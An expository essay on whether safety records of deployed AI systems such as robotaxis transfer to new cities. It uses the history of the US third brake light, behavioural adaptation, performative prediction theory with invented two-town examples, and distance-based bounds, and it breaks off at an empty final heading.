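# Local adaptation to deployed AI and the transfer of safety evidence to new places

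## What does a local safety record measure, and why might it not hold elsewhere?

People often change what they do when an AI system is deployed among them. Drivers who share streets with self-driving taxis learn how the taxis brake and when they give way. People who use a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or product to show them, learn what their clicks bring up. Meanwhile, the operator keeps changing the system. A count of accidents or complaints from one city or user base therefore describes the system together with the people who have grown used to it. Regulators and operators still use such counts to judge whether the system will be safe somewhere new, but how well the counts predict that is an open question.

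The problem is older than AI. Road safety researchers met it in the 1980s, with a brake light.

### The third brake light

Every new passenger car sold in the United States since September 1985 has had a third red brake lamp, centred at the rear and usually higher than the other two. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote the rule in 1983 after trials in working fleets. The first trial began in 1975 with 2,100 taxis in the Washington area, some with the extra lamp and some without, according to TR News' *Rear Guard* (1989). Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier (1981), in *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp*, followed 5,400 telephone company cars, half of them with the lamp, over 55 million miles in a year. Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick (1981), in *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems*,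 ran a similar trial with New York taxis. Kahane (1989), in *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data*, gives the reductions in the three trials as 54, 53 and 51 per cent.

Those percentages cover only "relevant" collisions, in which the driver in front was already braking. About two-thirds of rear-end collisions in the trials were relevant, so halving them removes roughly 35 per cent of all rear-end collisions.

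Even after discounting the trial results, NHTSA's researchers expected the lamp to prevent some 900,000 of the country's 4 million rear-end crashes a year, or 22 per cent. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) estimates the long-term reduction at only 4.3 per cent of all rear-end collisions, or between 194,000 and 239,000 crashes a year once every car and light truck has the lamp. That reduction still saves about three times the cost of the lamps in property damage alone. The trials correctly showed that the lamp prevents crashes but greatly overstated how many.

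The successive estimates show that the drop from 35 per cent to 4 can't all be attributed to drivers getting used to the lamp.

| Period and estimate | Who reported the crashes | Fewer rear-end collisions of all kinds (95% bounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet trials before 1983 | The fleets' own drivers | 34–36% |
| Summer 1986, NHTSA's first estimate | Police | 15% |
| 1987, NHTSA's second estimate | Police | 11.3% |
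| 1986, consistent method | Police | 5.1% (2.5–7.7) |
| 1987, consistent method | Police | 8.5% (6.1–10.9) |
| 1988, consistent method | Police | 7.2% (4.8–9.5) |
| 1989–95, consistent method | Police | 4.3% (2.9–5.8) |

Some of the drop came from how collisions were counted and analysed, not from drivers' habits. Fleet drivers reported their own collisions, mostly minor ones, while the later studies relied on police files. The trials counted collisions per mile, but police files contain no mileage, so the later studies compared rear-end collisions with other crashes involving the same cars. The 15 per cent estimate for summer 1986 was based on only 1,571 rear-damaged cars with the lamp. Kahane and Hertz reanalysed that year using about 25 times as many records and got 5.1 per cent. The 11.3 per cent estimate for 1987 was too high because the earlier method over-corrected for the age of the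 cars.

Kahane and Hertz measured the remaining fall in the lamp's effect, from 8.5 per cent in 1987 to 4.3 per cent from 1989 onwards, with one method in the same eight states, so adaptation is a plausible explanation. About a quarter of American cars had the lamp in 1987 and a majority had it by 1995, and drivers may have stopped noticing it as it became common. Kahane and Hertz offer this "novelty effect" only as a hypothesis, and it does not easily explain why the lamp's measured effect was lower in 1986, when it was newest, than in 1987, although the margins of error overlap. In 1987 the lamp also helped more in pile-ups of three or more vehicles than in two-car collisions, but by 1989–95 it helped less in pile-ups. This could be because drivers stopped noticing a lamp two cars ahead, or because taller vans and tinted glass hid it.

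So adaptation is a plausible cause of about four percentage points of the 30-point fall. It may also have caused some of the rest, though nobody can say how much. Hardly any driver behind a trial taxi had seen such a lamp before, and Kahane and Hertz doubted that differences in the data could explain the whole decline. Other unfamiliar lights also did well in trials. *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (1974) reports 60.6 per cent fewer rear-end collisions for San Francisco taxis with an amber deceleration light. The low long-term figure is fairly secure, because *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) found a 5 per cent reduction for 1986–91 using a separate source of data, insurance claims.

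The effect was similar across the eight states. Ten-year averages ranged from 4.2 per cent in Indiana to 6.8 per cent in Utah, a spread that chance could produce. A forecast for Missouri based on Florida's crashes would have been reasonably accurate, but a forecast for the early 1990s based on crashes in 1987 would have been about double the actual figure, even within one state.

### Records, benchmarks and sites

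A *safety record* is the number of harmful events at a site divided by the *exposure*, which is the amount of use there in miles, rides or sessions. For people, exposure means how much contact they have had with the system. The company Waymo runs robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). That is a record of 1.3 crashes per million miles.

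The number means little without a *benchmark*, the rate of harm in the absence of the AI system. The IIHS researchers compared Waymo with human drivers in the same places over the same period and found that its crash rate was 68 per cent lower, which implies a benchmark of about four crashes per million miles. Other benchmarks are defensible. Erick Guerra, who studies transport at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in Mass Transit's *Waymo, meet Pittsburgh* that the fair comparison is a professional driver in a new car, a tougher standard than the average motorist. The benchmark also needs to come from the hours the fleet works, because human drivers' risk of a fatal crash rises sharply late at night and at weekends, according to Waymo research described in Autonomous Vehicle International.

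A robotaxi's safety record covers only its *operational design domain*, which is the roads, areas, weather and hours its makers designed it for, so a record from dry streets is no evidence about safety in snow. The *source site* is the place or user base the record comes from, and the *target site* is the new one. *Transfer* means using the source site's record to predict safety at the target site. NHTSA did this when it used records from a few fleets to forecast 900,000 fewer crashes across a whole country.

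*Behavioural adaptation* is a change in what people do because an AI system is present among them. In the 1980s, road safety researchers argued over "risk compensation", the theory that when driving becomes safer, drivers take more risks until they face the level of danger they were already willing to accept. According to Pfafferott's *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, an expert group at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, chose the word "adaptation" because it describes the adjustment without assuming that theory. That caution was reasonable. A leading supporter of risk compensation had warned the British parliament that drivers in compulsory seat belts would endanger pedestrians and cyclists, but two years of data after the law took effect did not bear out the warning.

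In *co-adaptation*, people adapt and the system or its operator changes in response. Kahane and Hertz could treat the brake lamp as fixed because the device stayed the same throughout, but an AI system changes along with the people around it. Popular traffic simulators are poorly equipped to show this. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that they typically move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay recorded journeys, and that the traditional rules struggle to reproduce the variety and adaptation of real drivers. Replayed drivers cannot adapt to a robotaxi either, because their movements are already recorded.

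### Four reasons why a record may not transfer

In the IIHS figures, Waymo vehicles crashed 76 per cent less often than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent less often in San Francisco. Four things could explain such a difference between the cities.

Places can differ in their streets, weather, speeds and mix of traffic, all of which affect how often a system encounters dangerous situations. In 1989–95, the third brake light cut rear-end collisions by about 6 per cent away from traffic signals but by less than 2 per cent at them. A town with many signals would therefore benefit less from the light than open country would, even if the drivers were identical.

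The system may have changed since the safety record was compiled. Waymo (2025) says that when it enters a new city, it compares its driving there with a proven baseline and refines its software for local conditions where needed, and that these conditions are becoming fewer with every city. Such refinement is sensible, but it means the software in the new city is not quite the software that produced the record.

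Two equally safe services can have very different raw crash records if one is subject to a stricter reporting rule. Until 2025 a federal order required companies to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, whereas around half of all crashes in ordinary traffic go unreported. IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and judged only 22 per cent of them likely to be reportable to police.

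People at the new site may also respond to the system differently. Drivers at the source site may have had years to learn how the system behaves, or may have learned different lessons from it than drivers at the new site.

Statisticians and regulators call this general issue external validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) defines it as whether evidence extends to the populations, circumstances, periods and workflows in which a system will operate. People can begin to assess differences in the place, the system and the counting method before launch. Surveyors can map the target city's junctions and crash rates, the operator knows which software it will install, and officials can agree on one counting rule.

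People's response to the system cannot be measured in advance, because it does not exist until the system arrives. Researchers can watch how local drivers treat buses and learner cars, or ask residents what they would do, but these are only clues to habits that people have not yet formed. The standard statistical correction reweights data from the source site to match traits of the target site that were measured beforehand, and this works only if the system does not change those traits. Adaptation does change them, which is why the theory of performative prediction treats the situations a model encounters as depending on the model's deployment.

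### Adaptation can lower or raise risk

Drivers who learn that a robotaxi stops early might leave more room behind it, making rear-end collisions rarer. Drivers on the same street might also learn that it always yields and start cutting in front of it, which raises the risk of a collision.

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, offers a simple way to write this down:

$$\Delta S_{\text{act}} = (1+f)\,\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$$

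Here $\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$ is the change in safety that engineers would expect if everyone behaved as before, $\Delta S_{\text{act}}$ is the actual change, and $f$ represents people's response. If $f$ is zero, behaviour has made no difference. Between zero and −1, it reduces the expected change, at −1 it cancels the change, and below −1 safety changes in the opposite direction from the one expected. A positive $f$ adds to the expected change.

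Real cases fall across most of that range. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than other drivers, but still kept a larger margin against skidding. When researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, some types of crash became rarer and others more common, but the total did not change. In a five-year study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked pedestrian crossings, cars hit people on the marked ones about twice as often, relative to the number of people crossing. Sweden and Iceland expected more crashes when they switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, but road deaths fell substantially.

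For the third brake light, the value of $f$ depends on which figure we take as the engineering effect. With a long-term effect of 4.3 per cent, $f$ is −0.88 if we start from the trials' 35 per cent, and −0.49 if we start from the 8.5 per cent for 1987. Using −0.88 means attributing to drivers the part of the decline that came from police files, small samples and a faulty age correction.

The formula also shows what can go wrong in transfer. Suppose a system's engineering alone would cut crashes by 50 per cent. If drivers at the source site give it room, so that $f$ is 0.2, the record shows a 60 per cent cut. If drivers at the target site exploit its caution, so that $f$ is −0.4, the cut there is 30 per cent. The source site's record shows only the total cut, not how much of it came from the engineering and how much from local drivers' behaviour.

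How likely people are to adapt depends on the device. The OECD group, in Pfafferott's summary, expected adaptation mainly where people can perceive a change, act on it and get immediate feedback. A robotaxi in traffic fits these conditions well because anyone can pull in front of it and see at once whether it brakes.

### What would show that adaptation matters

Suppose a robotaxi service opens in a new city and keeps its software, counting rule and mix of roads constant. If adaptation matters for transfer, the service's safety record should change gradually as residents encounter the cars more often, much as the lamp's effect shrank between 1987 and 1989. Following distances, cut-ins and the gaps that pedestrians accept should shift over the same months, in a direction that explains the change. Differences between cities should persist after analysts adjust for place, software and counting,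 and a forecast that includes local behaviour should be more accurate than one that leaves it out. If adaptation does not matter, the record should stay level as exposure grows, and those adjustments should remove most of the differences between cities.

People might also adapt in the same way everywhere, as they seem to have done with the brake light, since the states differed so little. A record from a long-established site would then be a fair guide to the target site's later years but a poor one to its first months. Comparisons therefore need to match sites by how long people have lived with the system. Company-wide totals, such as the 270 million autonomous miles that Waymo (2026) cites, can't be used for this.

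Changes in driving behaviour are easy to misread because measurements can also reflect the mix of traffic and the type of road. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 drivers in a simulator and raised the share of automated trucks from 20 to 80 per cent. The share of following time that drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent, because they left more room behind trucks and there were more trucks to follow. They kept the same gap behind each type of vehicle throughout, so the fall does not show that they became more cautious. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) reports that its estimates of how people and automated vehicles follow one another are partly confounded with the roads where the data were collected, since the high-speed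 recordings of automated vehicles came from highways.

Kahane and Hertz could detect a small effect halving because their eight states recorded about 300,000 rear-end collisions a year. The IIHS study had 64 crashes, and a count that small has a chance error of roughly 25 per cent either way, about five times the change in collision rates as the brake light's effect faded. A robotaxi record with 64 crashes could therefore look level while the drivers around it were changing their habits.

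## How can two places that look alike respond differently to the same system?

Two cities can match in everything measurable before launch and still react differently once a system arrives. The theory of performative prediction, which grew out of a dispute about economic forecasting, explains how. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, illustrate this reply with a curve of the outcome against the forecast, where both lie between 0 and 1. If the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. A forecast at that point is correct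 even after everyone has reacted to it.

Two towns can have different curves that start from the same point. Without a forecast, both towns then have the same outcome, but the forecast that would come true differs between them. Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, in work that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out in *Performative Prediction*.

### The distribution map

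A predictive model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. A bank's model, for instance, turns an applicant's income and debts into a predicted chance of default. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ scores how wrong the model is on a case $z$, which here is one applicant together with what that applicant later did. If the cases come from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the model's *risk* is its average loss over that distribution:

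$$\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Training searches for the $\theta$ with the lowest risk, assuming that applicants behave the same whichever $\theta$ the bank picks. This assumption can fail when the bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants the model marks as risky, because the higher rate makes them more likely to default. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts a patient will soon be readmitted, arranges extra care and so prevents the readmission.

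Perdomo and colleagues therefore replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, a function $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that gives, for each deployed model, the distribution of cases that arises in response. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the distribution that its own deployment brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

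Because $\theta$ now appears twice, there are two ways to lower the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by imagining that a model $\phi$ is in use and the operator is thinking of replacing it with $\theta$:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

The first term is the new model's risk if people keep behaving as they do now, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in risk caused by people's response to the model, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering it "steering". A robotaxi operator could likewise reduce crashes by improving how its cars drive, or by running cars that other motorists learn to keep away from.

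### Stability and optimality

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on the distribution that this model has brought about, so retraining it on fresh data would return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the distribution that it would itself bring about.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In a slightly simplified form, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta$, the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu+\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is the squared error. Here $\mu$ is the coin's natural bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the coin responds to the prediction. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

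Suppose $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2. The stable model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads, and heads come up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, but heads come up 77 per cent of the time. Its forecast is less accurate, but its average loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

An operator can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking optimality is much harder, because it requires knowing how people would have responded to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data give no reason to change the model. Similarly, a robotaxi service that has reached a stable point at its source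 site could have software that fits its data well, even though those data don't show how people elsewhere would react.

### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point. In each round, the operator deploys a model, waits for people to respond, and picks the model with the lowest risk on the new data. The result depends on three quantities.

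- *Sensitivity*, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the distribution moves when the model changes: $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ treats each distribution as a heap of earth of the same total weight. It is the average distance one would have to carry the earth to turn one heap into the other by the cheapest route.
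- *Strong convexity*, $\gamma$, is the least curvature of the loss as $\theta$ varies. A loss with $\gamma$ above zero is shaped like a bowl with no flat bottom, so there is one clear best model.
- *Smoothness*, $\beta$, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable point, $\theta_{\text{PS}}$, and retraining approaches it from any starting model:

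$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert$$

If two models are a distance $d$ apart, the distributions they bring about differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. That difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the average loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$, its lowest point moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is below one, repeated retraining shrinks the distance towards zero, and all starting models converge to the same one.

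The guarantee disappears if any of the conditions fails. In one counterexample the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. Retraining can still settle without the guarantee. When Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with 18,357 applicants, only the lowest sensitivity they tested met the condition, but retraining also settled at other small values. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so there is little to gain from steering when the response is weak.

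### Two towns and one model

The theorem applies to one distribution map at a time, and two towns can have different ones. In an invented example, a robotaxi's software plans for $\theta$ cut-ins an hour, where a cut-in is another driver pulling into the gap ahead. Planning for more cut-ins makes the car drive more cautiously, which leads other drivers to cut in more often. Suppose the actual number of cut-ins an hour averages $1 + e\theta$, where $e$ measures how readily local drivers exploit caution, and the loss is half the squared error. For that loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so retraining settles if $e$ is between 0 and 1.

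Towns A and B have the same streets, weather and traffic. Before launch, $\theta$ is zero, and a car in either town has one cut-in an hour.

In A, $e$ is 0.2. The operator trains on data from before the launch and deploys $\theta = 1$. Cut-ins rise to 1.2 an hour. The next version uses $\theta = 1.2$, and cut-ins rise to 1.24. With further updates, $\theta$ and the average cut-in rate both settle at exactly 1.25, because $1 + 0.2\times1.25 = 1.25$.

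The operator then takes the same model to B, where $e$ is 0.6. Cut-ins there average $1 + 0.6\times1.25 = 1.75$ an hour, so the model's prediction is 0.5 too low. Repeated retraining in B moves $\theta$ to 1.75, 2.05, 2.23 and so on toward B's own stable point of 2.5. The error falls below a tenth of its first value after five rounds.

A survey of cut-ins before launch could not have shown this difference between the towns, because $e\theta$ is zero for any $e$ when $\theta$ is zero. More data from A would only improve the estimate of A's own $e$. Reweighting A's data to match B's measured traits would change nothing, because the traits already match.

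A single deployment in B would be enough if the operator knew that the response was a straight line. An average of 1.75 at $\theta = 1.25$ implies that $e$ is 0.6, so the operator could move directly to 2.5. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) notes that real populations are harder to model because they contain groups that respond through different mechanisms. Its method estimates the effect of the response by comparing nearby versions of the model, without modelling the response itself, but the operator must still deploy those versions among the people concerned. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) derives guarantees that carry over from a trial to a wider population, for cases such as an employment service that tries a model in one region first, but these guarantees need further assumptions.

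Retraining in B removes the prediction error but increases cut-ins. At B's stable point, the model's predictions are exactly right again, but its cars experience 2.5 cut-ins an hour, twice as many as in A. The loss in this theory measures prediction error, while a safety record counts harmful events, so the loss can fall while harmful events increase. In a town where drivers gave cautious cars more room, with $e$ at −0.2, cut-ins would instead settle at 0.83 an hour, below the level before launch.

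Operators may also train one model on data from several places. If this operator pools data from A and B equally, the model settles at 1.67 cut-ins an hour, the average of the two towns. That is wrong in both, since A has 1.33 and B has 2. Opening in B has therefore raised cut-ins in A from 1.25 to 1.33 an hour, although A's drivers are no more inclined to exploit caution than before. When an operator expands, a record can go out of date even at the site it came from.

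### Populations with memory

The basic theory assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, whatever models people have seen before. This distribution, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, describes the situation after everyone has finished adjusting. Adjusting might take hours when a navigation system changes its advice to drivers, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, or years when loan applicants have to work out how a bank makes its decisions.

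Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add memory by replacing the distribution map with a *transition map*, $d_t = \text{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$. The new distribution depends on the current model and on the distribution just before it. In one version, a share $\delta$ of the population catches up in each period:

$$\text{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t) = (1-\delta)\,d_{t-1} + \delta\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$$

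Suppose the operator launches the same software in both towns, with $\theta$ fixed at 1.25, and each month a quarter of the drivers who have not yet adapted do so.

| Months since launch | Cut-ins per hour in A | Cut-ins per hour in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| 12 | 1.24 | 1.73 |

An operator with a mature figure of 1.25 from A might run a two-month trial in B, find 1.19 in the first month and 1.33 in the second, and conclude that A's record applies to B. By the end of the year, that forecast would be far too low. Comparing the towns at the same time since deployment would give an earlier warning, since B's figure is already higher than A's after one month. But the difference is then only a quarter of its eventual size, and chance variation in real counts could easily hide it.

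People also learn at different speeds. In another version, Brown and colleagues divide the population into equal groups: the first responds to the current model, the second to the one before it, and so on. They simulated a credit market with three such groups and a bank that retrained its model every round. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2.4 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest, but the difference later disappeared. Similarly, a commuter who passes robotaxis every day may adjust to an update within a week, while an occasional visitor still expects the old behaviour. If the operator updates often, even a long-established site's record includes responses to several versions, some no longer in use.

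Brown and colleagues prove that keeping one model in place leads a population to the same final distribution from any starting point, provided that the population's next state depends weakly enough on its last state and on the model. Under that condition, long exposure is useful because the later years at an old site show where its population ends up, though they don't show where another site's population would. An average over the whole period is less useful because it combines the behaviour of people who had just met the system with that of people who were used to it.

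Memory also makes retraining less likely to settle. The condition tightens from $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ to $\varepsilon < 1/(1+\beta/\gamma)$. For the two towns, this lowers the limit from 1 to 0.5. Brown and colleagues use an outcome of $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the previous outcome, to show that the stricter limit is necessary. If the towns worked this way, A would still settle at a sensitivity of 0.2. In B, at 0.6, each retraining would make a change 1.2 times as large as the last, and cut-ins would keep rising until something outside the equation stopped them. An operator whose retraining had always settled in A would have no reason to expect cut-ins to keep rising in B.

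### Does deployment undermine itself?

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) draw a much broader conclusion from the fact that people respond. They call AI development "solipsistic" when it treats the world as a fixed source of data that does not react. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. Once others adapt to the policy, these probabilities depend on it and are written $P_\pi(s'|s,a)$. They call this *endogenous non-stationarity*, meaning that the system itself causes the environment to change. They call the difference between performance on historical data and after deployment the "train-test-deploy gap".

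They describe three channels of adaptation. People change their behaviour, as when pilots who rely on autopilot lose some of their flying skill. Institutions change their procedures, as when recruiters revise their criteria around screening software. Other algorithms adapt too, and pricing programs that learn against one another can keep prices high. For a robotaxi, the channels would be the habits of road users, the rules of the city and the driving software of rival fleets. Cities could differ in any of these, so B's response might differ from A's even if the drivers were identical.

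The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper under the heading *Position*, and most of it is argument, not proof. The definitions name possible effects without showing how large they are. The one formal proposition concerns "self-undermining", where a change that improves performance on historical data worsens performance after deployment. Its proof uses the chain rule to split the effect of the change into a direct part and a part that comes through other people's responses. Trivedi and colleagues assume that the direct part is positive and that the responses do enough harm to outweigh it. The conclusion follows immediately from these assumptions, but it is hard to establish whether they hold for a particular system.

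Evidence from road safety suggests that they do not always hold. In Evans's formula, a safety measure undermines itself when $f$ is below −1. For the third brake light, $f$ was above −1 even on the least favorable estimate. Marked pedestrian crossings are a better candidate for a self-undermining measure.

The examples Trivedi and colleagues collect are good evidence that people adapt, but weaker evidence that adaptation harms the system's performance. For example, habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps. This is a loss to the users, but it does not make the navigation less accurate. Auto-complete leads people to write more predictable text, which should make the next word easier to predict.

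Trivedi and colleagues also conclude that test performance does not predict performance after deployment under endogenous non-stationarity, which is too strong because their definition covers any response, however small. A model trained on data from before the launch is off by 0.2 in town A and by 0.6 in town B. How well the same test predicts performance therefore depends on the size of the response, and its forecast is tolerable in town A but poor in town B.

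Their discussion of multiple equilibria is more useful for transfer. A population may have several self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, and the timing or scale of a launch may determine which one takes hold. Drivers in one city might learn early to leave robotaxis room, with newcomers copying them, while equally patient drivers in another city learn to cut in. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues rules this out when sensitivity is low, because there is then only one stable point. Trivedi and colleagues support the idea with threshold models and experiments on social conventions, so it remains only a possibility for robotaxis.

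### Where the theory fits a robotaxi badly

A bank's model makes a prediction and the outcome arrives later, whereas a robotaxi acts continuously and each action affects the next situation. Perdomo and colleagues suggest treating a whole sequence of situations and actions as one case $z$. But $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ would then combine a driver's reaction during a three-second merge with a town's learning over three years.

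Later work models policies directly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets a deployed policy change both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. It proves that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if those changes are smooth and the training objective includes a suitable penalty term. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) also lets the environment depend on the previous environment, and measures this dependence separately from the response to the policy. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods of this kind aimed only at stable policies, which need not be optimal.

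These models still treat everyone else on the road as a single environment. A driver might meet the same fleet fifty times, test it once by pulling out early, and remember what happened. The slow and fast groups in Brown and colleagues' model capture some of this, but not the individual encounters that people learn from.

Sensitivity is also an awkward measure for a car, because it compares the change in people's behaviour with the change in the model's parameters, which other drivers can't see. Engineers could rewrite much of a robotaxi's software without anyone noticing, but a small change in how long it waits at a junction might be obvious to local drivers. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe variants in which people respond only to what a model does, and these suit traffic better.

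The convergence theorem requires a strongly convex loss, so it generally offers no guarantee for the neural networks in modern driving software. The basic theory also assumes that only the model changes the distribution, but in a real city, roadworks, new residents and fuel prices change it too.

The largest gap is the lack of real-world evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Such a study would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and it would cover only the models that the researchers had tried. Researchers instead use invented data, or add an assumed response to real data. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify that a real population follows a fixed transition map, let alone to measure how sensitive that map is, and they advise reading their guarantees as conditional statements.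 The values of 0.2 and 0.6 for the two towns are therefore only illustrations, and finding out how much real cities differ, if at all, would require observation on the road.

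## What can be guaranteed about a new population before deployment there?

An operator with data from town A can bound how much its risk would differ in town B, but only by assuming a limit on how strongly B's residents will respond to the AI. The bound follows from a short argument about distances between distributions.

### A bound with one unknown term

Let $\mathcal{D}_A^0$ be the distribution of situations in A before deployment, and $\mathcal{D}_A(\theta)$ the distribution after people there have adapted to model $\theta$, with matching symbols for B. Suppose the loss is *$L$-Lipschitz* in the data, meaning that the losses on two cases a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Ld$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other, so the average losses on two distributions differ by at most $L$ times $W_1$.

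Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One detour from A to B goes back to A before launch, across to B before launch, and forward to B after adaptation. This gives

$$|\text{PR}_A(\theta)-\text{PR}_B(\theta)| \le L\,\big[\,W_1(\mathcal{D}_A^0,\mathcal{D}_B^0)+W_1(\mathcal{D}_A^0,\mathcal{D}_A(\theta))+W_1(\mathcal{D}_B^0,\mathcal{D}_B(\theta))\,\big]$$

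Surveyors can estimate the distance between the two places by recording traffic in both before the system launches in B. The operator can estimate A's response if someone recorded A's traffic before the system arrived there. Nobody can measure the last term, B's response, before that launch.

Even the measurable distances take a lot of data to estimate. *Performative Learning Theory* uses a theorem whose bound on the error of an estimated distribution shrinks only as $n^{-1/\nu}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\nu$ is the number of measured traits. With ten traits, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as much data.

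In the invented towns with different cut-in rates, the distance before launch was zero, and the software at $\theta = 1.25$ added 0.25 cut-ins an hour in A and 0.75 in B. If we count cut-ins as the loss, so that $L$ is 1, and the response only adds cut-ins, the bound is 0 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The actual difference is 0.5. The bound is twice as large because it allows for the towns responding in opposite directions.

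The operator can get a numerical guarantee before launch only by assuming a limit on B's response. Methods that avoid this assumption require the operator to deploy something. For example, the method in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* requires deploying ten slightly altered versions and one candidate in every round if the software has ten adjustable parameters.

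### Why the bound says little about crashes

The loss from a crash has no useful Lipschitz constant $L$, because narrowing a gap by a few centimetres can turn a near miss into a collision and raise the loss from 0 to 1. The natural measure for events like this is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. The difference in crash probability per mile between the two towns therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance between their distributions of miles driven.

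If the total variation distance between two towns is 0.01, the bound allows up to 10,000 additional crashes per million miles, while Waymo's overall rate is 1.3 per million miles. To rule out even one additional crash per million miles, the distance would have to be about one in a million. No two towns are that similar, and even a single town differs by more than that between a wet day and a dry day.

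Checking such a small distance would also take a lot of driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a given event happens less than once per million miles, a fleet must drive about three million miles without the event occurring. The total variation distance covers every possible event, so checking it would take at least as much driving as counting the crashes.

The bound is weak because it treats every mile that differs between towns as a possible crash, although most differences are harmless. A tighter forecast needs assumptions about which differences cause crashes.

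### Splitting the error of a forecast

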